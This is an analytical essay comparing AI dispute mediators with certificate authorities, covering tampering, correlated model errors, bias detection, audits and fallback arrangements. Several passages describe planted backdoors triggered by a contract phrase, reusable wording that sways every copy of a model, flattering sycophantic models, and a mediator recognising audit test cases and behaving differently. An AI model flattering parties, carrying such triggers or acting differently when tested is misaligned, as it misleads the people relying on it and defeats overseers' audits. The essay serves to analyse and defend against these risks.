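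An update to a model can do harm without any misconduct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The two chatbot incidents show that one change can alter an AI system's behaviour for a great many people before its operator corrects it. Neither chatbot was mediating an agreement, and the Quebec case concerned a single award. Users noticed both chatbot faults because the answers were strange. They would be less likely to notice if a mediator's instructions had changed to favour landlords slightly, because its settlements would still seem sensible and would be private.

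An unapproved change to the AI mediator's instructions would affect every agreement the service handled until someone reversed it. The operator could notice the change most easily, by comparing the instructions in use with the approved version. An outsider would need access to the instructions or to a large number of results.

A mediator could do a different kind of damage by flattering both sides. If it privately told each side that its case was strong, both would be pleased but less willing to settle. Renee Jackson, the founder of Dyspute.ai, is wary of adding a score for the strength of a claim, and MedAItion notes that language models tend to be optimistic about anyone's case.

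One way to prevent unwanted changes is to fix the model in advance. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, proposes this for markets where people bet on events and someone has to decide what happened. Each contract would name an exact model version and prompt, and record both on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Traders could inspect both before betting. Locking the prompt would prevent tampering but also repairs, so a flaw discovered later would remain in every open contract that named the same version.

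### Planted flaws and inputs that sway every copy

Someone who can tamper with a model's training might teach it to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase in a contract clause. Every product built on that model would have the flaw. Competing companies can build their mediators on the same model, so two parties who deliberately choose different mediators may still be exposed to the same flaw. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, points out that a judge built on a single language model inherits all of that model's failure modes and has no way to correct itself.

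A mediator with a backdoor would mishandle only the agreements that contain the trigger. The result would look like an ordinary loss to the losing party, and testers would find the backdoor only if they happened to use the trigger. An attestation would not help, because it would confirm that the agreed model had run, and the backdoor would be part of that model.

a16z crypto considers this attack possible but unattractive, since the attacker has to spend heavily long before the contract exists and can't be sure of a payoff. That is a reasonable argument about one contract. It gets weaker as more agreements depend on the same model, because an attacker pays for the flaw once and can use it repeatedly.

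An attacker may not need to tamper with the mediator's training. Identical copies of a model tend to respond in similar ways to the same text, so a party who finds wording that sways the mediator can reuse it in other disputes or sell it. Shumailov and colleagues note that publishing a model makes this easier, because attackers can search for such wording on their own computers. But with current hardware, parties who want full proof of what ran need to be able to inspect the model, and that access also helps dishonest parties practise manipulating it.

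The pattern of a model's mistakes matters as well as their number. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, from a company developing such systems, notes that language models tend to favor the more confident account. Suppose a mediator chooses among six outcomes and is wrong 5% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the five wrong outcomes, an attacker who wants a particular one gets it by luck in 1% of cases. If the mistakes all fall on the same outcome, the mediator wrongly chooses it in 5% of cases, and the attacker can look for disputes where it would benefit him.

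Even a sound model fails if its source of facts is wrong. Gensyn reports that in April 2026 a betting market on the temperature in Paris relied on a single airport sensor whose readings contradicted every other source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with the sensor. Gensyn does not blame an AI system, but a thousand separate mediators that consulted that sensor would all have received the same false reading.

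The opposing party has the best chance of catching a manipulative document, at least where both sides see everything filed. But it can't catch manipulation in the other party's private conversation with the mediator. Adri keeps each party's private comments from the other side, so only the supervising mediator could notice. The supervisor can see the whole case, but may be managing hundreds of cases and leaving alone those that are going smoothly.

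### Honest bias

A mediator can also favour one side because of what it learned, without anyone intending it. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, Omer Er, one of the lawyers interviewed, warns that the 1,500 construction awards used to train the AAA's system contain the biases of the people who wrote them. This could entrench those biases and make it harder for a new legal argument to succeed.

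General-purpose models have a similar problem. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) cautions that they learn from text that contains human biases and may take an overly Western view, which could worsen outcomes in disputes between people from different cultures. Dyspute.ai instructs Adri to ignore demographic information. That may help, but a name, address or writing style can convey much of the same information.

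Human arbitrators are also biased, but a thousand of them will have different biases, so some of their errors will cancel out across the system. Errors from one shared model all tend in the same direction, as in the earlier calculation of correlated failures. However, people often have a personal stake in the outcome that a model lacks. On the betting site Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, and Gensyn cites a finding that in more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter also had a bet on the result. An operator who finds a bias in a shared model can also correct it for everyone at once, which is much harder with a thousand arbitrators.

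An unintended bias in the mediator affects every agreement of a certain kind, perhaps from the first day. It leaves no suspicious log entry or odd phrase in a file, so people can find it only by comparing many results.

### Outages and retired models

An outage is obvious to everyone, and it delays pending agreements but does not affect finished ones. The AAA's procedure gives parties ten business days for each written submission, so a day without the system would make little difference. A case can also go back to ordinary arbitration if the respondent declines the AI, but this option will remain useful only while enough human arbitrators are available to take the extra cases.

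A permanent withdrawal is more serious for an agreement that names a particular model. AI companies retire old versions, sometimes within a few years, and a supply contract or lease can last much longer. If thousands of contracts named the same version, all of them would need a new way to settle disputes when the company retired it, and parties already in dispute would have trouble agreeing on one.

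### Why a party may not see a slanted settlement

A domain's owner can check a certificate against the ones they ordered, but a party to a settlement has no record of the terms they would have received with an impartial mediator.

Suppose a mediator tilts its settlements by 2% of the amount in dispute towards the larger company. Fair settlements also vary, because the facts of each dispute differ, and the standard deviation is 15%. A single settlement therefore tells the smaller party almost nothing. If it averages the results of n agreements, the random variation in that average, called the standard error, is

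15% / √n

A party with 20 agreements has a standard error of about 3.4%, which is larger than the tilt. Using a standard statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate, the party would detect the tilt only about 9% of the time. It would need about 440 agreements to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An auditor with 10,000 agreements has a standard error of 0.15%, and the tilt is more than 13 times that.

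The auditor can tell whether the mediator is biased only if he knows what the fair average is. If larger companies receive 62% of the disputed amount, more data of the same kind will make that figure more precise but won't show whether the mediator favours them or they had better cases. Comparing the figure with past human awards may not help, because those may contain the same bias. Comparing it with results from an earlier version of the mediator would reveal a bias that began with an update, but not one that was there from the start.

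A tilt that affects only a few parties is even harder to find. If it applies to 100 of the 10,000 agreements, it moves the overall average by 0.02%, far too little for the audit to detect. Even if the auditor knew which 100 to examine, the standard error for them would be 1.5%, so he would probably miss the tilt.

The parties best placed to detect bias in an AI mediator may be the ones who benefit from it. A property company with thousands of disputes could measure a bias in its own favour, while each tenant sees only one settlement. If $50,000 were at stake in each of 10,000 disputes, a bias of 2% of that amount would cost each losing party $1,000 and shift $10 million in total.

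Human review does not solve this problem. An arbitrator who checks one draft at a time can catch an invented fact or a bad argument, but would not notice a settlement shifted from 60% to 62%, because both look equally reasonable. The AAA's review is also not fully independent of the system it checks. According to Mondaq, the AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The parties can object to the choice.

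### Which past agreements to reopen

An operator that discovers a fault in its mediator has to work out which earlier settlements the fault may have affected. If someone altered the mediator's instructions, those are the settlements reached between the change and the repair, which the operator can identify if its records of both times are reliable. But an intruder who can change the instructions may also be able to change the logs, as happened at DigiNotar.

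Once investigators know what a manipulative input or planted trigger looks like, they can search case files for it, though they may never learn what the trigger is. A bias present from the start casts doubt on every agreement of the kind it affects.

Privacy protections can make the search impossible. Shumailov and colleagues want the model to retain nothing, so that secrets can't leak. If the parties also delete what they submitted, nobody can rerun the case. A party that kept its documents has only its own submissions, and the other side may have good reason to withhold the rest. Even if the full file is available, a language model can by chance answer the same question differently, so one new result does not prove that the old one was wrong.

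Replacing a certificate restores what the site's owner had, but reopening a settlement takes something away from a party that may have done nothing wrong. By the time it is reopened, a contractor may have spent the settlement money, or a tenant may have moved to another city. The party that gained from the settlement will usually want to keep it as it is.

The law often supports that party. US federal law lets courts overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and courts generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. The Quebec court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator reached the decision, so its ruling gives little guidance on awards where both parties had agreed to use AI.

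In *LaPaglia*, the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 minimum for that type of federal case. Many of the disputes that AI mediators are likely to handle first would be even smaller. California's new law may give parties another argument in the state's courts, though Horton thinks a categorical ban could conflict with federal law. If both sides freely accepted a proposal, as with Adri, it is an ordinary contract, and a party would need a legal ground to escape it.

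Mistakes are easiest to reverse when everyone can agree on the right answer. In 2019 a faulty data feed gave Synthetix, a blockchain trading system, the wrong exchange rate for the Korean won, and traders profited from the error until it was discovered and the trades were reversed. The correct rate was easy to look up, but most settlements have no such figure to go back to.

When a small tilt affects many agreements, it may be better for the operator to pay compensation than to reopen them. In the example, the operator could pay each disadvantaged party $1,000, the average loss. Some would get too much and others too little, because nobody can tell how much the tilt changed any one settlement. But the other side could keep what it received, and the parties would avoid 10,000 new disputes.

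### When outsiders rely on the findings

Unlike a failed CA, which can endanger visitors to any website, a failed mediator mainly harms the parties that used it. A company that picks a careful mediator is safe from the careless ones, as long as its mediator doesn't share a model or some other component with them. The number of agreements that rely on any one mediator therefore matters more than the number of mediators.

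That protection depends on a real choice. The AAA requires both sides to consent, but they can do so in advance in a contract, and customers and employees often sign standard contracts they cannot negotiate. Purchases by software agents could weaken the choice further. The AAA supports the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that links an automated payment to a verifiable record of its terms. According to National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*, the parties can use the protocol to name a preferred way of resolving disputes. If a popular agent named the same AI mediator by default, a very large number of purchases could depend on that mediator without any buyer having considered the choice.

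A mediator's errors can harm people outside a dispute when others accept its findings as fact. Suppose an AI mediator wrongly finds that a builder's work was defective. At first the error harms only the builder. But if insurers, lenders and licensing boards accept the finding without checking it, they become relying parties, like browsers that accept a certificate. The builder's employees may then lose their jobs over a dispute they had no part in.

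In prediction markets, one decision about what happened already determines what every trader receives. Polymarket's question about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit attracted more than $240 million in trading, according to Gensyn. Token holders settled it by a vote that overturned the first answer. If an AI judge had replaced them, it would have decided the outcome for all the traders.

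A mediator that handles secrets can also harm people whose information the parties hold. In one of Duddu and He's examples, two parties compare their confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts. In another, a doctor searches someone else's database of patient notes. A leak from the model would expose account holders and patients who never agreed to use a mediator.

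## Which certificate safeguards would work for AI mediators

Safeguards that rely on spotting a bad result are weaker for AI mediators than for certificate authorities, because a party usually can't tell whether a settlement is fair. Limits on what a mediator may decide and plans for replacing it transfer better.

### Public records of private settlements

Certificate Transparency works because the logs publish every certificate in full. An AI mediator can't publish its settlements, since parties often choose mediation to keep the terms private. It could publish commitments instead. A commitment is a short value, computed from a document, that fixes the document's contents without revealing them. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes timestamping services that accept commitments to documents, such as a design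 a client may want to patent. These services sign a statement of when each commitment arrived, so the client can later produce the design and prove that it existed on that date.

A mediator could log a commitment to the outcome of each case, computed by hashing the outcome together with a long random number that only the parties keep. If the hash covered only the outcome, an outsider who knew the settlement was a whole number of dollars up to $100,000 could find it by hashing every possible amount. The log entry would also identify the model version and the instructions in use. The operator would publish one commitment for each version of these, so that people could see when either changed.

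Such a log would be most useful against tampering. If someone altered the instructions without approval, a new value would appear in the log and parties could ask why. After a fault, investigators could list the affected settlements without relying on records that an intruder might have rewritten, as at DigiNotar. But a log entry doesn't prove that the mediator ran the listed version. An attestation from the processor would help show this, if the parties trust the processor's maker.

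To check more than this, someone has to read the cases. An auditor could pick them at random after the mediator has logged them, so that the operator can't choose which files to show. If 1% of the files no longer match their commitments, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Parties would have to let the auditor read their files, and the sample would no longer be random if some refused. A mediator that tilts every settlement by 2% would still pass this test, because a biased settlement matches its commitment as well as a fair one does.

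### Limits on what a mediator may handle

Name constraints limit which domains a CA can sign for by listing permitted names, forbidden names, or both. An intermediate CA limited to bobswidgets.com can sign for shop.bobswidgets.com but not for google.com. A constraint on domain names alone would leave the CA free to sign for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1, so the industry's rules require the constraint to cover both.

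*X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA* (2019) points out that nothing stops a constrained CA from signing a certificate for google.com, and that a program which doesn't check constraints will accept it. The certificate standard therefore lets a CA mark the constraint as critical. According to a passage quoted in the source code of BoringSSL, a cryptography library, a program must then either apply the constraint to the names it covers or reject the certificate.

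Browser makers can also limit the domains for which they accept a CA's certificates, even if the CA hasn't requested a limit. On December 3, 2013, Google learned of unauthorized certificates for several of its domains, signed with an intermediate certificate under the root of ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Someone had installed the intermediate in a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) reports that Chrome blocked the intermediate immediately. Nine days after learning of the certificates, Google decided to restrict ANSSI to .fr and 12 domains for French overseas territories. French public services could keep their certificates, and Chrome would no longer accept ANSSI certificates for google.com, though it could still accept them for google.fr.

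Mozilla had trouble deciding which domains ANSSI should be allowed to certify. Mozilla's *Hard code ANSSI(DCISS) to french gov dns space* began as a plan to restrict ANSSI to gouv.fr, the French government's own domain. That would have excluded courts, universities and parliament, which were entitled to ANSSI certificates but used other domains. Mozilla adopted Google's wider list, which accommodated these institutions but left every other .fr site exposed to improper ANSSI certificates.

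An AI mediator could have similar limits on the kinds of dispute it handles and the amount at stake. The AAA already confines its AI arbitrator to documents-only construction disputes. As with certificates, someone other than the mediator should enforce the limit. For example, a payment service could refuse to release more than a set amount on an AI mediator's decision. If the mediator decided which cases were within its limits, a party who found wording that swayed its judgments might also sway that decision.

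A cap on the value of each dispute does little against a correlated failure. Even with a cap of $50,000, the 2% tilt in the earlier example could shift $10 million. Parties could also split a large claim into several small ones. A cap on the total number of agreements would contain the damage better, but it would have to apply across all services that use the same model. Otherwise, ten mediators with a limit of 1,000 agreements each could expose 10,000 agreements to one flaw.

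Someone would then need to know which model each service uses. Mozilla's records had a similar gap because CAs did not always have to report intermediate certificates with technical limits such as name constraints. In *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates*, Mozilla announced that CAs would have to disclose these too if they could be used for websites or email.

### Witnesses and repeated checks

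A CA can also share its power with others. In witness cosigning, which Syta and colleagues propose, the CA publishes a list of independent witnesses and their public keys. Before issuing a certificate, it sends them the proposed text and collects their signatures. A browser accepts the certificate only if enough witnesses, perhaps half, have signed it. A thief with the CA's key would therefore have to control many witnesses as well or show the forgery to honest ones.

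Thousands of separate signatures would make the certificate far too large. Syta and colleagues' system, CoSi, connects the witnesses in a tree and combines their signatures at each branch, so the final signature takes up about 100 bytes. The signature also records which witnesses were missing, so a few broken servers don't stop the CA from working. In tests with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds.

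The witnesses usually can't tell whether a key belongs to the bank named in a certificate. They can check that the certificate follows the CA's published policy, and they can publish what they have signed so that the bank may notice a false certificate. Witnesses for an AI mediator could confirm that the mediator ran an approved version and stayed within its limits, and they could prevent it from backdating a log entry. They could do this without seeing the settlement, but they could not tell whether it was fair.

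CAs already check from several places whether a customer controls a domain. An attacker may be able to divert a CA's request to his own server by falsely announcing to other networks that he can deliver traffic to the domain's addresses. SecurityWeek's *New Issuance Requirements Improve HTTPS Certificate Validation* reports that attackers have obtained fraudulent certificates this way. According to the Swiss CA SwissSign, CAs have had to confirm the result from at least two remote locations since September 15, 2025, and the minimum will rise to five by December 2026. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart.

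Checking a site from distant locations helps because a false route often affects only part of the internet, so some locations will still reach the genuine site. It doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the domain's own DNS records, since every location will then get the same false answer. Using several AI mediators would offer similar protection, but only against errors they don't share.

F-PKI, the system by Chuat and Krähenbühl, lets browsers rank CAs differently for different sites. A user might prefer an American CA for .us domains and another for the rest. An insurer that relies on mediators' findings could likewise prefer one mediator for building defects and another for medical bills. But F-PKI needs a clear test of when two certificates conflict, which is harder to define for mediators' findings, since two mediators who award 60% and 62% may both be reasonable. The domain owner's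 list of permitted CAs would be easier to adapt. A builder's contract could name the mediators allowed to judge its work, and insurers could ignore findings from any others.

### When three mediators vote

Suppose three AI mediators each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a delivery was late, and the majority decides. Let p be the chance that any one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

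3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so the vote eliminates all but one in 34 of the errors.

Now suppose that 30% of each mediator's error probability comes from a cause common to all three, such as a forged invoice that would fool any of them. This cause has a 0.3% chance of occurring, and then all three are wrong. The rest of the time, each errs independently with a probability of about 0.7%, and the formula gives about 0.015% for the majority. The total is

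0.3% + 99.7% × 0.015% ≈ 0.31%

The vote now eliminates only about two thirds of the errors. About 95% of the rest come from the common cause, and adding more mediators of the same sort could never bring the error rate below 0.3%.

The parties could instead accept only unanimous answers and send the other cases to a person. In the second example, about 2% of cases would go to a person, who could correct the independent errors. The parties would still accept the shared errors, because those cause no disagreement.

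Using a panel to protect against one mediator's mistakes also increases the risk to confidentiality, because the parties have to give their secrets to every mediator on it. If each mediator has an independent 1% chance of leaking its cases in a given year, a panel of three has about a 3% chance of at least one leak.

### How often language models share mistakes

The assumption of 30% may be too favourable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measured agreement on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched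 a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Two mediators with different names could be as closely related.

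Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so the models' agreement was not all error. But the result suggests that a party who loses unfairly before one AI mediator may not do much better before another.

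Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy in a different way. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

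Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. If this carries over to mediation, a party could gain an advantage by drafting its case with a model similar to the mediator. A second AI model would also be a poor auditor of the first, since it may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

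These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among N judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

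N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the result is 1.4. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the average judge's 71%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which matter more when judges are this accurate.

In the voting example, a common cause accounts for 30% of each mediator's errors, which produces an error correlation of about 0.3. If the correlation were 0.56 and also came from a single common cause, the majority would be wrong about 0.57% of the time. The parties would pay for three mediators but avoid less than half of the errors that one would make. This is only an illustration, because choosing between two responses is a different task from settling a dispute.

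The closest test to legal work is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The panel included some weak models, so a vote among the strongest might have done better. A few questions also depended on documents the models had not been given, which would make the models fail together. The paper concludes that giving models access to reliable legal sources is more promising than having them vote.

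Mediators often have to estimate amounts, and language models share errors there too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates. The correlation between different models' estimates was 0.59, so 30 models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

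Several copies of one model provide little more independence than a single copy. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies trading in a simulated market were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Giving copies different strategies for solving mathematics problems did not fix this in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026).

Some reported correlations exaggerate how alike the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even unrelated forecasters would have correlated errors.

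A panel of different models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, to 3.8. But on the first test the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models in the earlier comparison, so adding models with independent errors helps little if they are wrong too often.

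*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how different the models are. Parties should therefore compare the mistakes that candidate mediators make on test disputes with known answers. A human mediator is likely to make different mistakes from an AI model, but only if the human reaches a view before seeing the AI's draft.

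### Naming a substitute in advance

The parties to an agreement can name a substitute mediator in the contract, just as a website can set up a second CA in advance. They should also specify when the substitute takes over, for example after ten days without service or once an agreed outside body withdraws its approval of the original mediator. These terms are much easier to settle at the start than during a dispute, when one side may gain from delay.

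The substitute should run on a different model and a different company's servers. The contract also needs to require this for later versions, since either service could switch models without the parties noticing. The last resort should probably be a human mediator, if enough are available.

A substitute mediator can handle future disputes, but the parties also need a procedure for reopening past settlements. They could agree on what counts as a fault, who decides whether it affected their case, and how long they have to complain. They would also have to keep the case file. To protect it, they could encrypt it and split the key three ways, between themselves and a custodian, so that any two holders could open the file. Neither party could then block a review by withholding its part of the key.

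The parties could also leave part of each settlement with a neutral account holder for a year. In the example of the 2% tilt, they could hold back $1,000, the average loss. If a tilt was discovered during that year, the operator could correct it without asking anyone to return money they had spent. But across 10,000 settlements this would tie up $10 million, nearly all of it unnecessarily if the mediator turned out to be sound. The delay would hurt a tenant waiting for a deposit more than it would hurt a property company.

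Alternatively, the operator could carry insurance, since a small mediation company, like DigiNotar, might be unable to compensate everyone it harmed. The insurer might also be unable to pay, because a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from all its customers at once.

These clauses work best where the parties negotiate on equal terms. A company that writes a standard contract for its customers can choose a substitute it likes and set a complaint deadline that passes before anyone could detect a bias. Parties can generally write a reopening clause into a mediated settlement, but such a clause in an arbitration award may conflict with laws that make awards final.

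### Who could remove a mediator

No single organization has the power over AI mediators that root programs have over certificate authorities, because none controls the software that everyone uses to accept a mediator's decisions.

The AAA could withdraw its own AI arbitrator, but it would be judging a product it sells. A model supplier could cut off every mediator built on a faulty model, but it might hesitate because it also sells the product in question, and it could do nothing about mediators that use a rival's model. Courts are more independent, but they deal with cases one at a time, after somebody complains.

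The organizations that act on mediators' decisions are the closest equivalent to browser makers. Payment services could refuse to release money when the decision came from a mediator they no longer accepted, and insurers could disregard its findings. If software agents begin making contracts on a large scale, the companies that run them could control which mediators the contracts name. These organizations can act together quickly, but they also have their own interests. An insurer, for example, might prefer a mediator that tends to reject claims.

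A public body could keep the list instead. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for certificates, in which an international panel would decide which logs may cover which domains. They think this is manageable because the list would rarely change, and they mention ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, as a possible operator. A list of AI mediators would change every time a service updated its model, so a panel would have to work much faster or approve only versions that are rarely updated.

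Whoever can remove an AI mediator should also be able to use milder measures. Restricting ANSSI to French domains avoided a choice between trusting it fully and cutting off French public services. Similarly, a body that found a mediator unreliable on employment disputes could exclude it from those and let it continue handling construction cases. Removing a mediator is less disruptive than removing a CA in one respect, because finished settlements stay in force. But that also means removal doesn't help people the mediator has already harmed.

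A body with this power needs evidence, and audits might not supply it. Mozilla uses software to flag any intermediate that lacks an audit suited to the certificates it can issue. This finds missing audits, but eMudhra's weak keys passed two audit cycles. An audit of the company that trained an AI mediator's model wouldn't cover the instructions that the mediation service added, and an audit of the service might not find a backdoor in the model.

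The 2026 arrangements for AI in arbitration, such as the AAA's human review and California's new law, mostly cover individual cases. They do not specify who would test an AI mediator across thousands of cases or who could withdraw it from use.

An auditor could test for some biases without knowing what a fair settlement would be, by submitting pairs of invented disputes. The facts in each pair would be the same, but the larger company would be the claimant in one version and the respondent in the other. If a mediator tilts its settlements by 2 percentage points towards the larger company, the claimant's share will differ by 4 points between the two versions. Repeating the test many times would distinguish this difference from the mediator's random variation. However, a mediator that could recognize test cases might treat them differently, and the test would miss a bias that depends on something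 the auditor hadn't thought to swap.

### Agreements that need no trusted third party

Cryptography can sometimes replace the mediator. Suppose three subcontractors want to know their combined loss but don't want to reveal their own figures, which are 40, 70 and 90 thousand dollars. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

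| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss | 25 | 80 | −65 | 40 |
| B's loss | −10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| C's loss | 60 | −20 | 50 | 90 |
| Subtotal | 75 | 90 | 35 | 200 |

Each company announces only the subtotal of the numbers it holds, and the subtotals add up to 200, the combined loss. A real protocol draws the numbers from a fixed, very large range and uses arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a company learns nothing about another's loss from the numbers it receives. More elaborate versions can carry out any calculation the parties can write down exactly. For example, a buyer and a seller could learn whether their price limits overlap without revealing them.

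No outside mediator sees the secrets, so nobody can break into, bribe or remove one. Thousands of agreements could still depend on the same software, and a bug in it could affect them all, but anyone can inspect and test a short, fixed program more thoroughly than a language model.

The protection covers only the calculation. A subcontractor can still lie about its loss, just as it could to a human mediator. One party may also learn the result first and stop before the other learns it. In general, no protocol between two parties can rule this out without outside help. Most importantly, the parties need an exact rule, and many disputes are about what a word such as "reasonable" means. They could in principle run a language model inside such a protocol, but this is still far slower than running it normally. The model would also keep its biases, because the protocol hides the inputs but doesn't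 improve the model's judgment.

Parties can also keep an intermediary but take away its power to act alone. Yu and colleagues designed a system called DTKI in which each domain owner must approve every certificate with a master key, so a CA's signature is not enough. They claim that this protects users even if all the CAs and log operators conspire. The equivalent in mediation is a settlement that takes effect only when both sides sign it. This stops a hijacked mediator from imposing terms, but a party will still sign a slightly unfair settlement if it looks reasonable.
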